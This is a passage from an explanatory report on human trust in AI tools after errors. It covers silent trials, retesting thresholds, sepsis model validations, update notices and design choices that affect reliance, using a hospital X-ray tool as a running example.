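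The trial is good evidence that shadow running can detect both a failure and a recovery. It does not show how shadow running affects reliance, because nobody had abandoned the model and Kwong and colleagues did not measure whether doctors went on to use it. The evidence that seeing a system's results restores trust comes indirectly from experiments on beans and strangers, in which full feedback corrected people's pessimism.

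Much of the work in a shadow run is finding out whether the tool or the doctors were right. The head of radiology can reduce it by having a senior radiologist check only the films on which they disagree. If their errors are independent, the tool and the doctors would disagree on about 113 of every 1,000 films before the update, and the tool would be right on 47 of those. After the update, they would disagree on 68, and the tool would be right on 49. At 10 minutes a film, checking those 68 would take about 11 hours, compared with 167 hours for all 1,000. The radiologist would miss only the films that both got wrong, about one in 1,000 after the update.

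According to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, an American research hospital that runs an AI system in shadow mode needs an ethics board to decide whether the system counts as a medical device, and must check it for bias across groups of patients. The vendor may also charge for the system, even though the hospital isn't acting on its output.

### How shadow runs differ from real use

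*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a shadow run of a chest X-ray system in which radiologists could not see the system's outputs and so could not over-rely on them. This protects patients, but the run measures only the tool's performance, whereas in real use doctors may accept some of its wrong answers and reject some of its right ones.

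A shadow run can overstate how much a tool would add to what doctors already know. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, silently ran the second version of a widely used sepsis model during 198,494 visits and stays at nine American hospitals. Under one common definition of sepsis, its AUROC was 0.89, but this fell to 0.75 when they counted only predictions made before doctors had ordered a lactic acid test, which is part of the usual response to suspected sepsis. Some of the model's success may therefore have come from patients whose doctors were already worried. However, leaving out predictions made after doctors had ordered blood cultures or antibiotics did not lower the AUROC.

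Hiding the outputs also means the doctors learn nothing. If a silent trial shows that the X-ray tool has improved, the head of radiology may change her mind, but her doctors will still judge the tool by the collapsed lung until they see the results. She could instead reveal the tool's answer after each doctor has committed to a reading. The doctors would then get feedback, though some might read less carefully if they expect a second opinion.

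### One retrial each

If the tool is no longer running, the overseer has to try it again. Suppose an update has raised the accuracy of the better tool in the five-use example from 80% to 95%, and everyone who stopped using it now uses it once more.

An overseer who left after a wrong first answer has an estimate of 4/6. One right answer raises it to 5/7, or 71.4%, so she returns. Someone who left after the fourth use goes from 6/9 to 7/10, which is exactly the cut-off, and also returns. Someone who left after the third use goes from 5/8 to 6/9, which is still below the cut-off, and stays away. Of every 100 overseers, 28.3 left, and one right answer can bring back 25.1 of them. Since 95% of those 25.1 will get a right answer, the retrial brings back about 84% of those who left.

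If the overseers who left the worse tool also try it once more, and it is still correct 60% of the time, about 51% of them return to a tool they were right to leave.

A single retrial may bring back fewer people than this calculation assumes. An overseer might react fully to the original failure but, like the average participant in the delegation experiment by Biswas and colleagues, update only half as much as Bayes' rule prescribes after an ordinary success. A right answer would then raise her estimate from 66.7% to 69%, which would not be enough for her to return.

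### A fixed number of tests and a fixed threshold

A longer test separates good tools from bad ones much better. In the last three rows of the next table, overseers ignore their earlier estimates and decide by the test alone.

| Test | Share returning if the tool is now right 95% of the time | If it is still right 80% of the time | If it is still right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, added to the earlier estimate | 84% | 71% | 51% |
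| 10 answers, at least 9 right | 91% | 38% | 5% |
| 20 answers, at least 17 right | 98% | 41% | 2% |
| 20 answers, at least 15 right | Over 99% | 80% | 13% |

The right threshold depends on whether it is worse to accept a bad tool or reject a good one. Requiring 17 right answers out of 20 rejects nearly all the bad tools, but it also rejects most of the tools that are right 80% of the time, even though they are more accurate than the old method, which is right 70% of the time. Requiring only 15 accepts most of those better tools, but also more of the bad ones.

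The overseer should decide how many answers to collect before she starts. If she instead stops only when the results happen to look good, more testing makes her more likely to accept the worse tool. Suppose she left that tool after a wrong first answer and now keeps testing it until her estimate is back at 70%. She has a 60% chance of returning after one test, 69% within four, 71% within eight and about 76% if she never gives up.

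She should also choose the threshold in advance. Otherwise, whether she thinks 16 correct answers out of 20 is enough could depend on how much she wants the tool back or whether she is still thinking of the collapsed lung. A written rule also helps someone who revises her beliefs slowly, because she can follow it before she feels confident. *Accelerating health system innovation* describes a similar approach at Duke University's health system, where staff set performance targets relative to standard practice before they develop a model, and later test it silently on live data.

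Repeated tests create the same problem as open-ended ones. If an overseer runs the 10-answer test every month, a tool that is right only 60% of the time has a 43% chance of passing at least once in a year. Requiring a second 10-answer test after each pass reduces that chance to below 3%, and a tool that is right 95% of the time still passes both tests 84% of the time.

### When to test again

The simplest schedule is to test the system at fixed times, such as the first week of every quarter. This doesn't depend on anyone's enthusiasm or on news from the vendor, but the hospital pays for tests even when nothing has changed.

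A hospital that still has access to the software could instead send it a random sample of cases. A hospital with 20,000 films a year that sent one in 50 to the tool would collect 110 results in a little over three months. Random selection also stops people from testing only the films they expect the tool to get wrong, or only the easy ones. The experiments with changing buttons offer indirect support for regular retesting, since people who kept going back to both buttons adapted quickly when the buttons' values swapped.

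Testing only when a new version comes out saves effort, but it works only if the overseer hears about the release. It also misses changes that do not come from the vendor, such as the new file format in Toronto. A new version may not be an improvement. Eyuboglu (2024) points out that updates to commercial AI services can lower their benchmark scores, and that researchers have rarely compared the same service before and after an update.

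The silent run by Dutta and colleagues was a test of this kind. Independent evaluations had found that the first version of the sepsis model performed poorly. The vendor released the second version in November 2022. The hospitals trained it on about 250,000 of their own patient visits and stays, and the silent run began in March 2024.

The researchers chose in advance which kinds of alert threshold to examine. At one threshold, the model caught 82% of sepsis cases, but staff would have had to evaluate about nine flagged patients to find one with sepsis. A hospital could reasonably conclude that the model was better than its reputation and still decline to use it. The study is direct evidence about the new version's accuracy, but it did not measure whether anyone who had rejected the old version changed their mind.

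### Rare failures

A test of 20 answers can show that a tool is usually right, but not that it is safe from rare errors. If a tool fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance at 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 20 clean runs, the tool could still fail about one time in seven. To bring the bound down to 1 in 1,000, an overseer needs about 3,000 clean runs. If the tool fails once, she needs about 4,700 runs in total.

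The office worker's AI tool might make a serious error in one task out of 200. She would need about 600 tasks without a serious error to bring the upper bound on the tool's serious-error rate down to that level, but she has only 400 tasks left.

The head of radiology has a harder problem, because she can measure how often the tool misses a collapsed lung only on films that show one. To show that it misses no more than 1 in 100, she needs about 300 such films, all sorted correctly. If one film in 200 shows a collapsed lung, a shadow run would have to cover 60,000 films, or three years' work at a hospital that takes 20,000 a year. She could get an answer within days by running the tool on 300 films of collapsed lungs from the archive, but only if old films resemble new ones, which they did not in Toronto.

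The rule also holds only if the runs are independent and the tool stays the same. If all 3,000 films come from one scanner, they will not reveal a defect that appears only with another, and the count has to start again after any update to the tool.

### Results from other users

Twenty people who stopped using a tool can each try it once and pool their answers to get the benefit of the 20-answer test.

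In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of the sepsis model on the same patients. They pooled results from 227,091 visits and stays at four American health systems that had switched to the second version while the first kept running silently. The second version did better at every site, with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first.

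One of the four was the University of Michigan, whose hospital had turned off its sepsis alerts in April 2020. All four were using the first version for alerts before they adopted the second, so Michigan had apparently resumed automated alerts before it switched versions.

A hospital reading these results would learn that the update was an improvement, but not how well it would work on its own patients. When Wong and colleagues set the model to catch 60% of sepsis cases at each site, 26% of flagged patients in Oregon had sepsis, compared with 13% in Michigan. The alert threshold ranged from 14 to 37 across sites, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alerts or far too few. The first version's performance had varied even more. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests in which that version's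 AUROC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

Test results are harder to pool when hospitals run their tests differently. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports on a review that found large differences in how hospitals conduct silent trials and what they measure. Another review, *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, found little direct evidence of how organizations monitor, adapt and retire AI models in everyday practice.

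Published results can influence people who are using a system. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) found that people's trust in a model depended on both its stated accuracy and the accuracy they observed, and that the observed accuracy could change the effect of the stated figure. Someone who remembers a serious failure may therefore give less weight to a good published result. The study provides direct evidence about trust in AI, but it did not examine people who had stopped using a system.

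### Telling people what an update changed

Vendors can announce an improvement at very little cost. *What Lies Beneath?* (Mohanty, Lim and Luther, 2023) suggests that even current users may need to be told. In its experiment, 252 people were asked to match American Civil War portraits using facial recognition software. In each of eight rounds, the software used either a 2017 model or a better one from 2021, chosen at random, and participants then judged whether it had changed since the previous round.

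Participants correctly judged whether the model had changed 48.9% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. They reported a change 57% of the time when there had been one and 62% of the time when there had not. Yet the old model returned an average of 378 possible matches per search, and the new one returned 20. Participants rated the new model as more accurate, at 34 compared with 18 on a scale from −100 to 100. People can therefore appreciate better results without realizing that the system has changed.

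Mohanty and colleagues also followed 10 regular users of a photo identification website that had added the new model. These users knew about the new model and could switch between it and the old one with a button. They preferred the new model for 54 photos, the old one for 27, and both together for 19. A button like this lets people retry a model with almost no effort, although none of the 10 had stopped using the site.

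A notice can also restore trust after errors. In *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise* (2024), Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves had 300 people judge a simulated AI's identifications of shapes or animals. The AI was right 80% of the time in the first ten rounds, 20% in the next ten, and 80% in the last ten. Before the last ten, participants read an apology, a denial, a promise to do better, a message that the model had been updated, or nothing.

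The update message restored the most trust, raising it above its original level. Better performance without a message restored only part of it. This is direct evidence that trust can recover after an AI fails, but participants had to keep looking at the AI's answers, so it does not show that a notice would bring back someone who had stopped using it. The AI had improved in every group, but its accuracy had only returned to 80%. The rise in trust above its original level therefore suggests that a notice can create more trust than the improvement justifies. Announcing an update that fixed nothing might also create unjustified trust.

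Changing a system's explanations can also change how much people say they trust it without changing how often they follow its advice. In *Watch Out for Updates*, Wang and Yin (2023) changed an AI's explanations after a supposed update but kept its recommendations the same. When participants knew something about the subject, their stated trust shifted according to how well the new explanations fitted what they already believed. But Wang and Yin found no reliable effect on how often people followed the AI's advice. A vendor that measures only stated trust could therefore wrongly conclude that an update notice had changed people's reliance on the system.

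A demonstration gives people evidence they can judge for themselves. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) compared ways of presenting an AI update in a study of 280 people. Participants corrected a simple AI player as it collected colored balls and avoided lava on a grid. After each of five rounds of corrections, the researchers offered a new version of the player and warned that it might be better or worse. One group received only a notice, and the new version took over automatically. The others watched the old and new versions play side by side and chose between them. The two versions played on the board where the participant had just corrected the player, on a random board, or on the board where their scores differed most.

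Which board people saw mattered most when the update had made the player worse. In that case, people who saw the board with the largest difference chose the better version 73% of the time, compared with 42% for people who saw the board they had corrected. However, seeing the corrected board again helped people judge whether the player had improved on that board.

A vendor that shows the head of radiology its new version correctly reading the film with the collapsed lung is giving the second kind of demonstration. She would learn that the update fixed the error on that film, but not whether the tool now makes mistakes on others. Films on which the two versions disagree would be more useful, as long as someone other than the vendor selects them. Otherwise, the vendor could leave out the ones the new version gets wrong.

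At the end of the experiment, participants could earn a bonus by playing a round themselves or letting the AI play it. Those who had seen the largest differences chose the AI most often, but the gap was statistically significant only when compared with the random-board group. None of them had given up on the AI beforehand, so the experiment is indirect evidence that demonstrations can win people back.

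Even an improvement can cause trouble for people who return to a system, because they may remember where the old version was reliable. Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* describes experiments in which a more accurate update made people and AI perform worse together because it did not match what people had learned to expect. Before the X-ray tool goes back into use, the doctors should therefore see any films that the old version sorted correctly and the new one gets wrong.

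## Ways to keep people using a system that sometimes errs

Once people have abandoned a system, bringing them back takes a test, a notice or a demonstration. Other designs act earlier by changing how people react to an error, so that fewer of them leave. Such a design should keep people using a good system without keeping them on a bad one. Most experiments have measured only whether use goes up, usually with a system that outperformed its users.

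### Letting people adjust the answers

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) looked for a remedy for the reaction they had found in their original experiments. Participants forecast high school students' percentile ranks on a mathematics test. They could use a statistical model (not AI in today's sense) that they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Some had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all, while others could adjust them within limits.

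In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with a machine learning model that predicted how many bicycles people would rent in a given hour. People rented an average of 190 bicycles an hour, and the model was typically off by 80.

| Experiment | Permitted change | Share choosing the model |
|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues, first experiment | None | 32% |
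| | Up to 10 percentiles per forecast | 76% |
| | Any change to 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, second experiment | None | 47% |
| | Up to 10 percentiles | 71% |
| | Up to 5 percentiles | 71% |
| | Up to 2 percentiles | 68% |
| Bohlen and colleagues | None | 51% |
| | Up to 50 bicycles | 74% |

Being allowed to change the model's forecasts mattered much more than how large the changes could be. People who could move a forecast by only 2 percentiles chose the model about as often as those who could move it by 10, and those who chose it moved its forecasts by 1.3 percentiles on average. Changes that small do little to reduce the model's average error of 17.5 percentiles, so people seem to have wanted some say in the result more than the power to correct it.

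Forecasts also became more accurate, because more people used the model. In the bicycle experiment, the average error was 110 for people who could adjust the model's predictions and 128 for those who could not.

The third experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues comes closest to the situation after a failure. Its 818 participants made ten forecasts, learned their average error and then chose a method for ten more. Over 80% chose to use the model in some form. But everyone could choose an adjustable version for the second ten, so we don't know how many would have abandoned the model without that option. Participants also saw only an average error, which is less striking than a single missed collapsed lung.

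In the second round, people who could adjust the model's predictions by up to 10 percentiles were off by 17.9 percentiles on average, compared with 20.3 for those who could adjust them freely and 24.5 for those who relied on their own judgment. People had chosen their own method, so some of the difference may reflect their skill rather than the method.

Letting people adjust a model's forecasts may also help them learn how well it performs. In the first two experiments, people who rejected the model never saw its forecasts, while those who adjusted them saw every one. People who see the forecasts and also find out the right answers can notice when the model improves.

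The effect also extends to human forecasts. In a further experiment, letting people make small changes raised the share who would use the model from 46% to 69%, and the share who would use another, non-expert participant's forecasts from 21% to 41%. Being allowed to make changes seems to make people more willing to accept imperfect help of any kind, even when they might do better without it.

A tight limit on changes would also be unacceptable for X-rays, because a doctor who sees a collapsed lung must be free to overrule the tool completely. The result then depends on whether people change the answers that are wrong. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) gave 292 people the same student task and a choice between forecasts from a model and equally accurate ones from another person. Participants chose the model 66% of the time when they had to accept its forecasts, and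 7 percentage points more often when they could change them freely. But they were less likely to change the forecasts with the largest errors, and their changes made the results less accurate overall. They received no feedback that could have taught them to do better.

People who are free to overrule a system may rarely do so. RisCanvi, a system used in Catalonia, predicts whether prisoners will reoffend. According to *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, its users agree with it 96.8% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it flags go on to reoffend. Many of those agreements may concern prisoners it rated as low-risk, so the agreement rate does not show how many false alarms its users accept.

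### Showing that a system learns

People may give up on a machine after an error because they expect it to repeat the error. In *How to overcome algorithm aversion*, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) told participants about either a psychologist or an algorithm that had judged 80% of people's personality traits correctly. Participants rated the psychologist's ability to learn from mistakes at 5.8 out of 7 and the algorithm's at 4.5.

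In another experiment, 300 people chose whether a psychologist or an algorithm would evaluate someone's personality. When they knew nothing about the algorithm's record, 27% chose it. The share choosing it rose to 51% among people who read that it had been right 80% of the time, and to 66% among those who read that its accuracy had been 60% for the first three months, 70% for the first six and 80% for the first year.

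The last group may have had good reason to choose the algorithm more often. If those figures are running totals and the algorithm did the same amount of work each month, it was right 80% of the time in months four to six and 90% in the second half of the year. That makes it better than an algorithm that was right 80% of the time throughout. An improving record is therefore evidence of a better algorithm, and a vendor cannot honestly show one for a tool that has not improved.

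A system's name is much weaker evidence. Reich and colleagues asked 200 people whether to judge the quality of an artwork themselves or leave it to a machine. Of those told the machine was an "algorithm", 44% left it to the machine, compared with 67% of those told it was a "machine learning algorithm". Neither group knew how accurate it was. Reich and colleagues recommend that companies use the longer name, but vendors of bad tools can use it too.

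None of the experiments by Reich and colleagues included an algorithm that was clearly worse than the human alternative. Participants also read about errors instead of experiencing them. Watching a system improve may also encourage people to use it. In a 2021 experiment by Berger and others, which Reich and colleagues cite, people forecasting the number of calls to a call center were more likely to rely on an algorithm after watching it get better over successive trials.

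### Explaining errors and apologizing for them

*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies of automated aids that predate modern AI. According to *Perfection Not Required?* (Weisz, Muller and colleagues, 2021), people in these studies grew more distrustful after seeing an aid make errors, unless they had an explanation of why it might err. But the explanation also raised trust and reliance when the aid did not warrant them. Weisz and colleagues cite a similar finding by Ehrlich and others that people were more likely to accept a poor recommendation when given a good reason for it.

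An explanation is most useful if it helps people predict which answers will be wrong. Suppose the X-ray tool, before its update, misreads 7 of every 100 films, including 4 of the 10 taken with the patient lying down. If the vendor explains this, the doctors can read those 10 films themselves and leave the other 90 to the tool. It will read 87 of those 90 correctly, or 96.7%, compared with the doctors' 95%. The head of radiology was right to switch the tool off for all films, but with this explanation she could have kept it for most of them.

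If the vendor had said only that the tool can misread unusual films, the doctors would not have known which films to read themselves. They might have forgiven the error without getting better at avoiding the next one.

An apology contains little information, and in an experiment by Pareek and colleagues it restored less trust than a message saying that the AI had been updated.

The more likely a vendor is to send a message without fixing the fault, the less trust the message should restore. Suppose the head of radiology thinks there is a 50% chance that the vendor has fixed it. If vendors apologize whether or not they have fixed anything, an apology should leave her estimate at 50%. But suppose every vendor that has fixed its fault can show a passing result from an independent test, and only one in five of the others can. A passing result should then raise her estimate to 83%.

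### Showing how a model works

Showing people how a model reaches its answers can make them less willing to accept those answers. MIT Sloan's *What is algorithmic aversion?* describes a field experiment at Tapestry, a company that owns several lifestyle brands. The employees who decide how many of each item to send to each store received recommendations from either a model whose reasoning they could follow or an opaque machine learning model.

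The allocators accepted the uninterpretable model's recommendations more readily. When they could inspect a model's workings, they looked for problems and sometimes overruled it. They also knew that colleagues had developed and tested the uninterpretable model, which made them more willing to accept it. The experiment does not show how much each of these two differences between the models mattered.

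Higher acceptance benefits the company only if the recommendations are good. An allocator who inspects a model and overrules a bad recommendation is doing what her employer should want. Colleagues' involvement can be a good reason to trust a model if they tested it properly and could have rejected it.

Bohlen and colleagues found that explaining a model's predictions had little effect on whether people chose to use it. They showed some participants charts of how the time of day, the weather and other factors changed the predictions. Of these participants, 64% chose the model, compared with 60% of those who saw no charts, a difference that could be due to chance.

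### Showing which answers to doubt

A confidence display can help people keep using a system without accepting everything it produces. Weisz and colleagues interviewed 11 software engineers about a prototype that translated code between programming languages and highlighted in red the parts where its confidence was lowest. In an earlier test, the underlying model, now long outdated, had got only 35% of translations right on its first choice. The engineers worried about its quality, but less so because they would review and test the code anyway. The highlights and alternative translations also helped them find errors.

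Having people check the system's answers works well when checking an answer takes much less effort than producing it. It works less well for a doctor checking whether an X-ray tool has missed a collapsed lung, because the doctor has to read the film, which is the work the tool was supposed to save.

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested a simulated assistant that stated its confidence in every answer. Laypeople answered science questions and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms. Each participant worked through 30 problems, answering first alone and then again after seeing the assistant's answer. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust.

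In the science task, people working alone were right 67% of the time. One version of the assistant gave confidence levels spread evenly between 50% and 95%, and these matched its accuracy. If someone is equally accurate on every question, accepts the assistant's answer only when its confidence is at least 67%, and otherwise uses her own, she should be right about 76% of the time, compared with 72.5% if she accepts every answer. With the study's overconfident assistant, the same rule would make her right only 69% of the time, because answers it gave with 95% confidence were right about 80% of the time.

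Doctors saw accurate confidence figures throughout, but their decisions still varied with their trust in the assistant. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% at other times. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when their trust was lower.

Srinivasan and Thomason then adapted the assistant to the user's level of trust. It gave reasons for its answer when trust was low, and reasons the answer might be wrong when trust was high. This reduced inappropriate reliance (accepting wrong answers or rejecting right ones) by up to 38% and improved decision accuracy by up to 20%. Forcing people to pause reduced over-reliance but not under-reliance.

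This is a harder test than most, because the assistant was slightly less accurate than the doctors, at 71% compared with 74%. The design succeeded by pushing people toward acceptance at some times and away from it at others. However, it depended on measuring how much people trusted the assistant, and the researchers had to keep asking them because they could not estimate trust accurately from behavior alone. Participants also had to look at all 30 answers, whereas an overseer who has switched a tool off will not see its explanations, even if they are suited to her level of trust.

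### Warnings before first use

A warning can make the first error less of a surprise. Suppose that, before they start, the overseers in the five-use example see an independent test in which the better tool got 40 of 50 answers right. Combining this result with their initial belief, they estimate its accuracy at 44/55, which is still 80%. A wrong first answer now lowers the estimate only to 44/56, or 78.6%, so nobody stops using the tool. If the worse tool got 30 of 50 right in such a test, they would estimate its accuracy at 34/55, or 62%, and would never start using it.

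A vague warning that all AI makes mistakes doesn't help people judge which tool is better. If it only makes them more patient, fewer will leave a tool that is better than the alternative, but more will also keep using one that is worse.

Even a precise warning may fail if people do not know how accurate they are themselves. In *Beware the performance of an algorithm before relying on it*, Tse, Hanaki and Mao (2024) had 288 students in Osaka forecast share prices 30 days ahead. Each student could use one algorithm, either a good one with an average error of 4.9% or a bad one with an average error of 18.4%, and the instructions stated that error. The students' own forecasts were off by about 8%, but only those who first practiced on ten other shares could find this out.

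The table shows how far students moved their own forecasts toward the algorithm's when they could change them freely, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way).

| Practice beforehand | Good algorithm | Bad algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Students saw their own errors | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Students saw their own errors and the algorithm's | 0.48 | 0.17 |

Without practice, students moved their forecasts about halfway toward the algorithm's, whether it was the good one or the bad one, although they knew how inaccurate the bad one was. In both cases, they thought their own forecasts were slightly worse than the algorithm's. Students who used the bad algorithm would have been more accurate if they had ignored it. When they had to choose between its forecast and their own, their average error rose from 8.2% to 10.3%.

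Practice reduced reliance on the bad algorithm much more than on the good one. Students who had practiced still did worse with the bad algorithm than without it, but practice is one of the few designs that researchers have shown to help people tell a good system from a bad one. A hospital could do something similar by having its doctors read 100 archived films with known answers before they first use a tool, then showing them their scores beside the tool's.

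### When a design keeps people on a bad system

A design that increases people's use of a system regardless of its quality replaces under-reliance with over-reliance. When Tse and colleagues let people adjust a bad algorithm freely, people relied on it about as much as on a good one, and their forecasts got worse. Earlier tests of adjustable algorithms by Dietvorst and colleagues and by Bohlen and colleagues had missed this danger because each used a single model that was better than most participants, so nearly any design that increased its use would have improved the results.

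Whether such a design does more good than harm depends on what share of tools are good. Suppose the old method is right 70% of the time, a good tool 80% and a bad tool 60%, so that each overseer who keeps using a tool gains or loses 10 right answers per 100. If the design keeps 20 more of every 100 overseers using any tool they try, it does more good than harm only when more than half of the tools are good. If it keeps 20 more on a good tool but only 5 more on a bad one, more than a fifth of the tools need to be good.

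A design that persuades people to keep using a system a little longer can do more good than harm if they soon find out which answers were right, because those who stay with a bad tool will see its errors and can still leave. The students in Osaka received no feedback during the main task, and neither did the participants in Sele and Chugunova's experiment.

Feedback on ordinary answers protects less against rare and severe errors, because doctors may not learn that they should have stopped using a tool until a patient is injured. A hospital should therefore test for these errors separately before it tries to make its doctors more forgiving of the tool's mistakes.
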